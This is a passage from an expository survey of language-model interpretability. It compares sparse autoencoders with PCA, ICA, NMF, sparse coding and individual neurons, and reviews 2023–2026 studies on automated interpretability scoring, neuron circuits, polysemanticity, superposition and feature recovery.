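Independent component analysis (ICA) first rescales the data so that the variance is equal in every direction. It then rotates the axes until the projections onto them look as unlike a bell curve as possible. ICA assumes that features are statistically independent and that their values don't follow a bell curve. Sparse features fit the second assumption well, since they are zero on most tokens and large on a few.

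Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a table of activations by the product of two tables with no negative entries, one of directions and one of coefficients. It assumes that parts add up and never cancel. Barez and colleagues explain that most work on neural networks uses semi-NMF because activations are often negative. Semi-NMF allows negative entries in the directions but not in the coefficients.

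Classic dictionary learning, or sparse coding, also assumes sparsity, but it learns its dictionary by alternating between two steps. It searches for the best sparse coefficients for each vector while holding the dictionary fixed, then improves the dictionary while holding the coefficients fixed.

PCA and ICA return at most d directions, so they can't give each feature its own direction if the layer has more than d features. If exactly one of the three features at 120 degrees in a plane is active at a time, always with strength 1 and each equally often, the variance is ½ in every direction, and PCA can't distinguish one direction from another. ICA returns two perpendicular axes, which can line up with at most one of the three features. Sparse coding and sparse autoencoders can use three directions.

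### From photographs to transformers

Sparse coding came to language models from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field applied it to patches of natural photographs and obtained a dictionary of short, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Machine-learning researchers later trained sparse autoencoders on images. *Position* (2025), a paper on what sparse autoencoders are good for, traces the TopK rule to work by Makhzani and Frey from this period. Other groups factored word vectors into sparse sums of simpler meanings.

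Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to transformers in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021). They learned a single dictionary for the outputs of several layers, using an iterative method with non-negative coefficients. The dictionary had fewer directions than the space had dimensions.

The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a reason to look for more directions than a layer has dimensions. In a 2022 interim report, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer and obtained a large overcomplete dictionary. That report motivated the work of Cunningham and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues also credit Sharkey's group with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options.

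### How a language model scores a direction

To compare methods, researchers needed a score that they could compute for many directions without reading examples by hand. Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier in 2023. One language model describes what a direction responds to, and another tries to predict the direction's activations from the description alone:

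1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text, record the direction's activation on every token and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 and ask for an explanation.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, with five other high-activation fragments and five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
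4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the direction's score.

A score of 1 would mean a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the explanation is no help. Scores vary a lot within one dictionary. Among the first five latents in a dictionary for layer 1 of a small model, one that GPT-4 described as responding to the letter W scored 0.55, while one it described as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

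### The Pythia experiments

Cunningham and colleagues applied this procedure to the residual stream of Pythia-70M, an open model with six layers and 512 dimensions. They scored 150 directions from each of five sources: a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents, the raw coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. The autoencoder's latents had much higher average scores than the other directions in the early layers, and ICA scored highest among the other four sources. The raw coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected in a space without a privileged basis.

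The sparse autoencoder's lead shrank in later layers. By layer 4, counting from 0, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the autoencoder offered almost no improvement. Perhaps sparse autoencoders work less well in later layers. The drop could also come from the scoring, because features near the output may be easiest to describe by the tokens they promote, and the scoring gave GPT-4 only the text that activated them.

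Cunningham and colleagues also used less data for ICA than for the autoencoders, because ICA converged slowly. They fitted ICA to about 4 million residual-stream vectors and trained the autoencoders on between 5 and 50 million. They gave PCA as much data as the autoencoders. Their results therefore can't show how much of the autoencoders' lead over ICA came from the extra data.

They did rule out two simpler explanations of the latents' lead. When they scored on random fragments alone, all the scores fell but the latents stayed ahead, especially in early layers. The latents might also have scored higher because they have thresholds. A latent's bias is negative in practice, so it stays inactive on weak inputs, whereas a PCA direction is active for everything on one side of the origin. To test this, they allowed only the strongest PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, matching the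 autoencoder's average number of active latents. The thresholds explained only a small part of the difference.

They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. The high ratings therefore don't depend on an overcomplete dictionary, so they are weak evidence for superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

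Ratings concern only what activates a direction. To test effects on behaviour, the team used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a model should complete with "Bob". This is the indirect-object task. They ran Pythia-410M on a variant with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and saved the latents' activations at one layer. They then ran the original sentence and moved a chosen set of latents to the saved values, replacing each activation vector x by

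x′ = x + Σⱼ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

Here cⱼ is latent j's activation on the original sentence, c̄ⱼ is its activation on the variant, and fⱼ is its direction. Because the formula adds only a difference, it doesn't change whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The team measured how close the edited model's output probabilities came to those for the "Vanessa" sentence. They used a search over 50 examples to choose the order in which to patch the latents, and repeated the whole procedure with PCA directions.

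At layer 11, the sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches and smaller edits than PCA to bring the output equally close to the target. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty lost this advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. With a strong penalty, however, the reconstruction was worse, and even patching many latents left the output further from the target. These results are better evidence than the ratings because they involve the model's behaviour, but they come from a single task and leave out ICA, the strongest alternative.

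### Latents against neurons

Bricken and colleagues compared latents with the 512 neurons of an MLP layer, which are a stronger baseline than residual-stream coordinates because the layer has a privileged basis. They focused on one of the dictionaries they trained, which had 4,096 latents, and excluded 460 latents that were dead or almost never active.

The team trusted human judgment more than any automated score. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one reads only the examples that activate them most strongly, so the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The rubric covered his confidence in the explanation, its specificity, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the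 unit's effect on the output. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The median interval for latents scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

Anthropic's Claude also predicted activations better for latents than for neurons. In a further test, Claude used only the explanation of what activates a unit to judge which tokens the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. The autoencoder had no built-in advantage in this test, because its training never uses the effects of its directions on the output.

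One latent responds to Arabic script, a feature that is hard to find by inspecting individual neurons. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The team checked the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic only once. The neuron whose activity most resembled the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

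Templeton and colleagues repeated the automated comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons, and the latents again scored higher. They also checked whether the autoencoder had just rediscovered neurons from earlier layers. For 82% of the sampled latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

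Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 autoencoders on 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language. For each task, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the answer. The best latents did better than the best residual-stream coordinates. Some of this advantage may come from having more candidates to choose from, since the autoencoders had up to 16 million latents, far more than the residual stream has coordinates.

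Neither the Claude nor the GPT-4 study compared autoencoders with PCA, ICA or matrix factorisation. For models this large, there was evidence only that the method could be run and that its latents did better than neurons and raw coordinates.

### Would a stronger solver do better?

Sparse coding is the closest alternative to the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried several classic sparse coding methods but abandoned them, partly because the methods overfitted. They preferred the autoencoder because it scales to billions of vectors, and because they worried that a stronger solver might find features that the network itself can't access.

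The case for scale is hard to dispute, but the concern that a solver can be too strong deserves more scrutiny, because a weak encoder has drawbacks. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) uses the term "amortised inference" for the encoder's one-pass estimate of the coefficients. The amortisation gap is the difference between this estimate and the best sparse solution.

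O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an encoder with one linear step followed by ReLU cannot reduce this gap to zero when there are more features than dimensions and any two features may be active together. This holds even if a better algorithm could recover every combination exactly.

The three features in a plane show why. Suppose an encoder always recovers the correct strengths. When only A is active, with strength 1, the pre-activations must be (1, p, q), where p and q are zero or negative so that ReLU removes them. When only B is active, also with strength 1, they must be (r, 1, s), where r and s are zero or negative. Because the step before ReLU is linear, the pre-activations add when both features are active, giving (1 + r, 1 + p, q + s). The first two must equal 1, so r and p are zero. Repeating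 this for the other pairs shows that each pre-activation must depend only on its own feature. That would require three linearly independent functions of the plane's two coordinates, which is impossible.

This is a worst-case result, so a simple encoder may still do well on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier theorems that guarantee this under stronger assumptions. The result also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers.

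To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They matched learned latents to true features and averaged the correlations. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the coefficients, sparse coding estimated the coefficients more than 10% better than the autoencoder, and its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. However, each method had only 1,024 training examples, so this is weak evidence about the setting with billions of vectors for which Anthropic chose the autoencoder. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and half a million examples, they supplied the true coefficients and compared only encoders. An MLP encoder's advantage over the simple one was slightly larger than in the small version of the test.

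They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens. GPT-4o wrote explanations for 500 latents from each dictionary, and a second copy of GPT-4o used them to predict which new examples would activate each latent. The F1 score combines precision (the share of predicted activations that were real) and recall (the share of real activations that were predicted).

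| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active latents per token | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear step and ReLU | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder was better on every measure except sparsity. The iterative method used fewer latents but had a larger error. O'Neill and colleagues say their iterative solver was poorly tuned, and they could not explain why the MLP scored so much higher. They didn't test TopK or JumpReLU autoencoders.

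These results are good evidence that a stronger encoder need not make latents harder to interpret. They don't settle Anthropic's worry, because a latent can be easy to describe even if the network never uses it. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to one step is too strict because activations are the product of many layers. But this explains how the network produces features, while Anthropic's worry was about how the network uses them. A better reply is that a deep network can extract a feature over several later layers, so some of what a one-step encoder misses could still be usable. Testing this would require changing those latents and measuring the effect on the network, which this study didn't do.

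### What interpretability ratings measure

A high score shows that a short description predicts a direction's activations on the sampled text, which matters because a direction that nobody can describe is not much use in an explanation. But a description that is far too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues discuss an example from Bills and colleagues, in which a unit activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it responds to any "stop" still scored well. Suppose the five high-activation fragments all contain "don't stop" and the five random ones don't contain "stop" at all. The broad explanation then fits all ten fragments, even if the unit stays inactive for 90% of the occurrences of "stop" in ordinary text.

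The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Checking properly for false alarms requires predicting activations on a lot of ordinary text. Gao and colleagues found this too expensive with GPT-4, so they used simple word patterns as explanations instead.

Directions with simple triggers also tend to get higher ratings. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, measured how much preceding text each ICA direction needs before it responds. The directions whose values were least like a bell curve tended to need the least text, often only the token itself. Such directions are easier to explain from a few examples than one that depends on a whole paragraph, however consistently it responds. Later layers contain more directions that depend on context, which may partly explain why the autoencoder's lead shrank with depth in Pythia.

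A rating also doesn't show whether the network uses a direction or how much of the layer the dictionary has missed. In later experiments, random controls matched some of these scores, which further weakens them as evidence of what a network has learned.

### Old methods, better implemented

Some of the other methods have since done much better than they did in 2023. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used semi-NMF to decompose MLP activations in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. They kept only the largest entries of each direction, so each direction describes a small group of neurons that are active together. For example, one group was shared by all seven days of the week. Amplifying it in GPT-2 Large made every day's name more likely, while amplifying the neurons specific to one day made that day's name more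 likely than the others.

They tested whether each direction responded more to new sentences about its concept than to neutral ones. Semi-NMF did about as well as the large public autoencoders, and better than an autoencoder of its own size trained on the same data. They then amplified directions while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the text expressed the concept and remained fluent. Semi-NMF beat the autoencoders on this second test in every layer examined.

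The steering experiment compared 100 semi-NMF directions with 100 latents drawn at random from much larger public dictionaries. A method limited to 100 directions tends to find broad, common patterns, which may be easier to steer with than random latents from a very fine-grained dictionary. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 directions across all their experiments, and Barez and colleagues note that systematic large-scale comparisons are still lacking.

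Shafran and colleagues left PCA and ICA out of the steering test, citing earlier results from Cunningham and colleagues, among others. Leaving out ICA may have been premature. Liu and Han point out that the 2023 comparison used a general-purpose implementation that isn't suited to language-model activations. With a million vectors per layer, they found that the standard procedure converged for only 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. When they scaled every vector to length one and counted a layer as converged once 95% of its directions had settled, the number rose to 10.

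They then drew 150 ICA directions at random from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B. Annotators labelled 127 of them with high confidence, after testing the labels on sentences written to activate the direction or to narrowly miss it. One direction responded to "after" in "after I finished my homework" but hardly at all to "when" in the same position. The exercise included no autoencoder latents, so it doesn't show which method is more interpretable. ICA was competitive with public autoencoders on a standard benchmark of how well a few directions can identify a concept.

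ICA also takes far less compute. Each autoencoder in Google's original Gemma Scope collection needed 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the whole collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. But ICA can't find more directions than the layer has dimensions. Liu and Han recommend it for a first look at a layer, before deciding whether a large dictionary is worth training.

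## Whether single neurons are interpretable after all

The human raters who found latents far more interpretable than neurons were studying a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. In 2026, several groups studied the neurons of modern language models and found them much easier to understand than those ratings had suggested. If they are right, researchers who study an MLP block may not need to look for directions other than its neurons.

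The same results bear on several questions that are easy to confuse. Neurons are sparse if only a small share of them matters for any one token or task. They are monosemantic if each responds to a single concept. Neurons can be sparse without being monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still responded to several concepts. Even if neurons had both properties, researchers would still need a way to interpret the residual stream, which has no neurons and is where they now train most sparse autoencoders.

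### Circuits built from neurons

A circuit is a small set of a network's units that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers had usually built circuits from latents because they expected circuits of neurons to be far too large. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this expectation on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and after "The parent", the reverse. Harder sentences have a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

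The score for a sentence is the model's logit for the correct verb form minus its logit for the wrong one. (A logit is the raw number that the model converts into a token's probability.) For each of four sentence types, the team used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it:

1. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the score, treating the same neuron at two token positions as two units.
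2. Put the k units with the largest contributions in the circuit.
3. Set every other unit to its average activation over the dataset and run the model on the test sentences.
4. Compute the circuit's faithfulness, which is (score with the circuit − baseline) / (score of the full model − baseline). The baseline is the score with every unit at its average.

If the full model scores 4, the baseline is 0 and the circuit scores 3.8, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's units to their averages. If the circuit contains everything relevant, this should lower the score to the baseline.

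Earlier comparisons measured the MLP block's output, after the matrix W₂ has mapped the neurons' activations back to the size of the residual stream. That output has no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons themselves, before W₂, and found circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits of latents.

A better way of estimating each unit's contribution closed the rest of the gap. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a unit's gradient over several points between its values on the two sentences of a pair. It took ten backward passes through the model, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP freezes most of the model's nonlinear operations at the values they take on the sentence, then multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient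 of this simplified model.

RelP also needs a correction for the way neurons work in newer models. In Llama, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is SiLU(g) × u. SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, equal to g multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with g. If RelP treats that number as a constant s, the activation is sgu. Multiplying each of g and u by its own gradient and adding the results gives g(su) + u(sg) = 2sgu, twice the true activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product so that the contributions add up to the right total.

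With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. They did as well as latents from the Llama Scope autoencoders for MLP outputs. Neurons were also competitive with latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Quadrupling the width of the 2B model's dictionary barely shrank the circuits of latents. A circuit of neurons also has no reconstruction error, because it uses the model's own activations.

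The team then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to study the same question in another model, and found groups of latents for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into the same groups. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name other states' capitals. Suppressing any of the six groups changed the model's top answer, except the group for the general idea of a state. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

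These results make a good case for using neurons as the parts of a circuit, but the tasks are narrow. A neuron fixed at its average still supplies whatever it contributes to every sentence, so the 200 neurons are the ones that distinguish singular from plural, and the model needs many more to produce the sentence. The neurons in a small circuit also don't have to match clean concepts. The group for saying "Austin" included a neuron for words ending in "un", and one of the Dallas neurons responded mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

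### How many neurons each token needs

To measure sparsity in general, researchers remove neurons while the model processes ordinary text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the AI startup Goodfire did this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the team set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, which would take a loss of 2.00 to about 2.06.

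In each layer, the model kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts. It also kept all of its shared expert, an extra block that processes every token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group inneratom-ai (2026) counted the shared expert too and found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the group ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. The model is still sparse by this count, but less so than by the original one.

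More importantly, inneratom-ai tested how sparsity changes with model size. Goodfire's figures came from one model, so the group tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each, it measured how many neurons it had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% budget. In all four families of dense models, which have no router and use every neuron, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

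| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share supports the claim that neurons are sparse. But the number of neurons the model needs matters more to someone trying to follow the computation, because an explanation has to account for all of them. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons come to about 4,600 per layer for a single token. A sparse autoencoder commonly describes a layer with 32 to 150 latents. The comparison is rough, because the two counts aren't matched for accuracy and an autoencoder can shorten its description by leaving things out. Still, it shows why a researcher might want a dictionary even for a layer with sparse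 neurons.

This count of 286,000 neurons is far larger than the 200 in the agreement circuits because it covers everything the model needs to predict ordinary text almost as well as before, whereas those circuits cover a single grammatical contrast.

### The argument that most neurons have one main job

A short list of important neurons would be much less useful if each neuron had several unrelated meanings. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that such neurons are rare. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence.

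Cammarata's estimate for language models counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation separately. In the formula SiLU(g) × u, the factor u can have either sign, so one neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others. He calls these two sides the neuron's poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

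Cammarata warns against treating the 90% as precise. It depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool reported unrelated functions for this neuron because it used only the preceding text, so it missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when strongly active, but these samples were small.

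Part of the essay revisits InceptionV1, the image classifier that supplied the best-known evidence for superposition in a real network. *Zoom In* described a car feature that spreads into a set of dog neurons in the next layer, as though the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata, who found this circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says that no later neuron uses the combination. He considers the pattern ordinary generalisation and knows of no other published circuit like it. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he also now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. *Zoom In* had specifically rejected a shared shape as the explanation.

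Cammarata got stronger evidence by retraining the classifier, InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he made architectural improvements of the kind that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons had forced the original network to mix unrelated features, one would expect the smallest networks to mix them most. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can occur, but InceptionV1 now looks like a poor example of it.

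AlexNet, another image classifier, does seem to have neurons that are hard to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares them with the principal components of the network's activations and finds the components more complete and more interpretable. However, AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is compatible with the idea that dated architectures make neurons hard to interpret.

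Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron's responses spread from one input to a related one, and from there to another. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably call it polysemantic.

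This would explain how the neuron acquired its meanings, but its activation still doesn't show whether the text contained "iy" or "do it yourself", so a single weight leading out of it stands for several possible connections. Judging relatedness after the fact is also risky, because one can link almost any two inputs with enough intermediate steps. A high rate of "related" meanings is convincing only if raters find such links much less often for a control, such as a random direction.

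The essay drew enthusiastic praise and some sharp criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture, and put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. Hilton's objection could hold even if most neurons have one main job, because knowing what each part of a machine responds to is far from knowing how hundreds of thousands of parts work together. inneratom-ai is preparing a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

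### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire have provided firmer evidence than the audits. They tested whether a neuron does the same job in each text that activates it, rather than whether those texts look alike. For each activation, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used the neuron's output, then grouped activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

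They also found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Descriptions of neurons also work best at these extremes. Someone who samples from all of a neuron's activations will therefore see many texts on which it hardly affects the model, and may underestimate how coherent it is at the extremes. This probably doesn't explain all of the difference from 2023, because that year's ratings of neurons in the one-layer transformer covered strong activations as much as weak ones.

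AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, since a much too broad description can also pass it.

Simulation was a harder test. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions, and the test measures how much of that damage can be repaired by putting back activations predicted from the description alone. For strong activations, the simulated values repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague description would be unlikely to do so well, because the simulation has to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The remaining 27% is a reminder that a description can be right about a neuron's subject and still miss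 part of what the neuron does.

In the last test, the judge model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that drives the neurons, rather than a coincidence in the examples. The neurons may also respond to other triggers that nobody has described.

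A neuron inside an expert may look selective partly because it receives only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups of tokens with groups from k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from grouping the tokens. The group hasn't repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, so the result may not hold there.

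### What a neuron writes

Most studies of neurons start with the text that activates them. A neuron's output is simpler. Whenever the neuron is active, it adds one fixed vector, its column in W₂, to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they contribute to the model's output.

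One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires in a question about a password-cracking program and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by these inputs. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention the name. The neuron's activations are negative in these cases, so it adds the reverse of its output vector.

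Shone and Dunlap interpreted output vectors with the J-lens, a tool for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. As Anthropic explains, the J-lens is an average of Jacobians, which are tables of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another does. Shone and Dunlap checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled.

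This figure is lower than most estimates of polysemanticity partly because it counts cases in which a neuron contributes unrelated concepts at the same time, whereas the usual definition counts unrelated inputs that activate the neuron on different occasions. The "John" neuron is polysemantic only under the usual definition. Knowing its output may be enough to predict the model's next word, but a monitor that used the neuron to detect talk of password cracking would raise a false alarm on the Gospels.

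The figure also depends on the lens. The J-lens weights every token position equally, including some with very noisy gradients. Another project in the same programme has since developed a version that mostly discards the positions responsible for poor readouts, and it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Repeating the study with that version would show how much the noise affects the figure.

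Shone and Dunlap also studied how models recall facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which had seemed to be a reason to give up on interpreting single neurons. They found that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so the fact is spread over neurons that a person can interpret.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks in a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their triggers and outputs, without any training or labelled examples. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. For steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden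 behaviours in finetuned models. Neurons therefore seem good enough to be a serious baseline for any learned dictionary, especially since the model already contains them.

### The residual stream has no neurons

None of this work makes the individual coordinates of the residual stream interpretable. Even if every neuron had one meaning, the residual stream could still be in superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron adds its own vector to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, where at most 4,096 vectors can be at right angles to one another.

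Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that the compression happens in the residual stream and not in the neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would create too much noise from interference.
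- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
- A network could correct the errors caused by interference, but this is probably not worth what it costs.
- A Goodfire method called VPD, which breaks a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

The last reason is the most direct evidence, because a block that computed more features than it had neurons would presumably need more components than neurons. But this evidence depends on VPD finding all the components. The first and third reasons are estimates of drawbacks, and it isn't obvious how well they carry over from toy models to large ones. Linsefors's position at least explains how neurons could look interpretable in 2026 while sparse autoencoders kept finding interpretable directions in the residual stream.

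Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, start instead from the view that neurons are polysemantic and that each contributes to different features in different contexts. But the problem they study would remain even if Cammarata were right. When one unit writes a vector to the residual stream and a later unit reads from it, the strength of their direct connection, called a virtual weight, is the dot product of the vector written and the pattern read. If there are more units than dimensions, many virtual weights can't be zero.

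With the three directions at 120 degrees, if one unit writes along B and another reads along A, the virtual weight between them is −½, even if A and B have nothing to do with each other. Turner and colleagues call such a connection an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Someone reading the weights will see what looks like a meaningful connection between two units that may never be active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic had already found many virtual weights that went unused across millions of tokens. So neither clean neurons nor a perfect dictionary is enough to let someone read a network's algorithm directly from its weights.

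Neurons might still supply part of a dictionary for the residual stream. Their output vectors would be the directions and their activations the exact coefficients, so no encoder would be needed to estimate them. Such a dictionary would need each neuron's output to keep the same meaning across layers, and Shone and Dunlap found that it roughly does across most of them. But a dictionary of neurons would leave out what the attention blocks add, and describing one token in a large model could take hundreds of thousands of entries.

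A learned dictionary can also find combinations that no single neuron represents. Most of the latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled in Claude 3 Sonnet had no close match among the neurons of earlier layers. Some of those latents may just add up several neurons that write similar vectors. If so, a good way of grouping neurons could replace them. Arora and colleagues list better clustering among the main things that neuron circuits still lack.

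## What has been proved about recovering features

Researchers have no list of a real network's features to check latents against, but they can assume that such features exist and work out mathematically when an autoencoder would find them. The usual assumption is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength that is positive when the feature is active and zero otherwise. A theorem built on this assumption shows which conditions would have to hold before anyone could read latents as features, but it is not evidence that a real layer fits the assumption.

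Recovery can fail in three ways. The data may have several equally sparse descriptions, in which case no method can determine which one is right. Even if there is only one, the loss may be lowest at features other than the true ones. And even if the true features give the lowest loss, training may get stuck before it reaches them.

### When the data have only one sparse description

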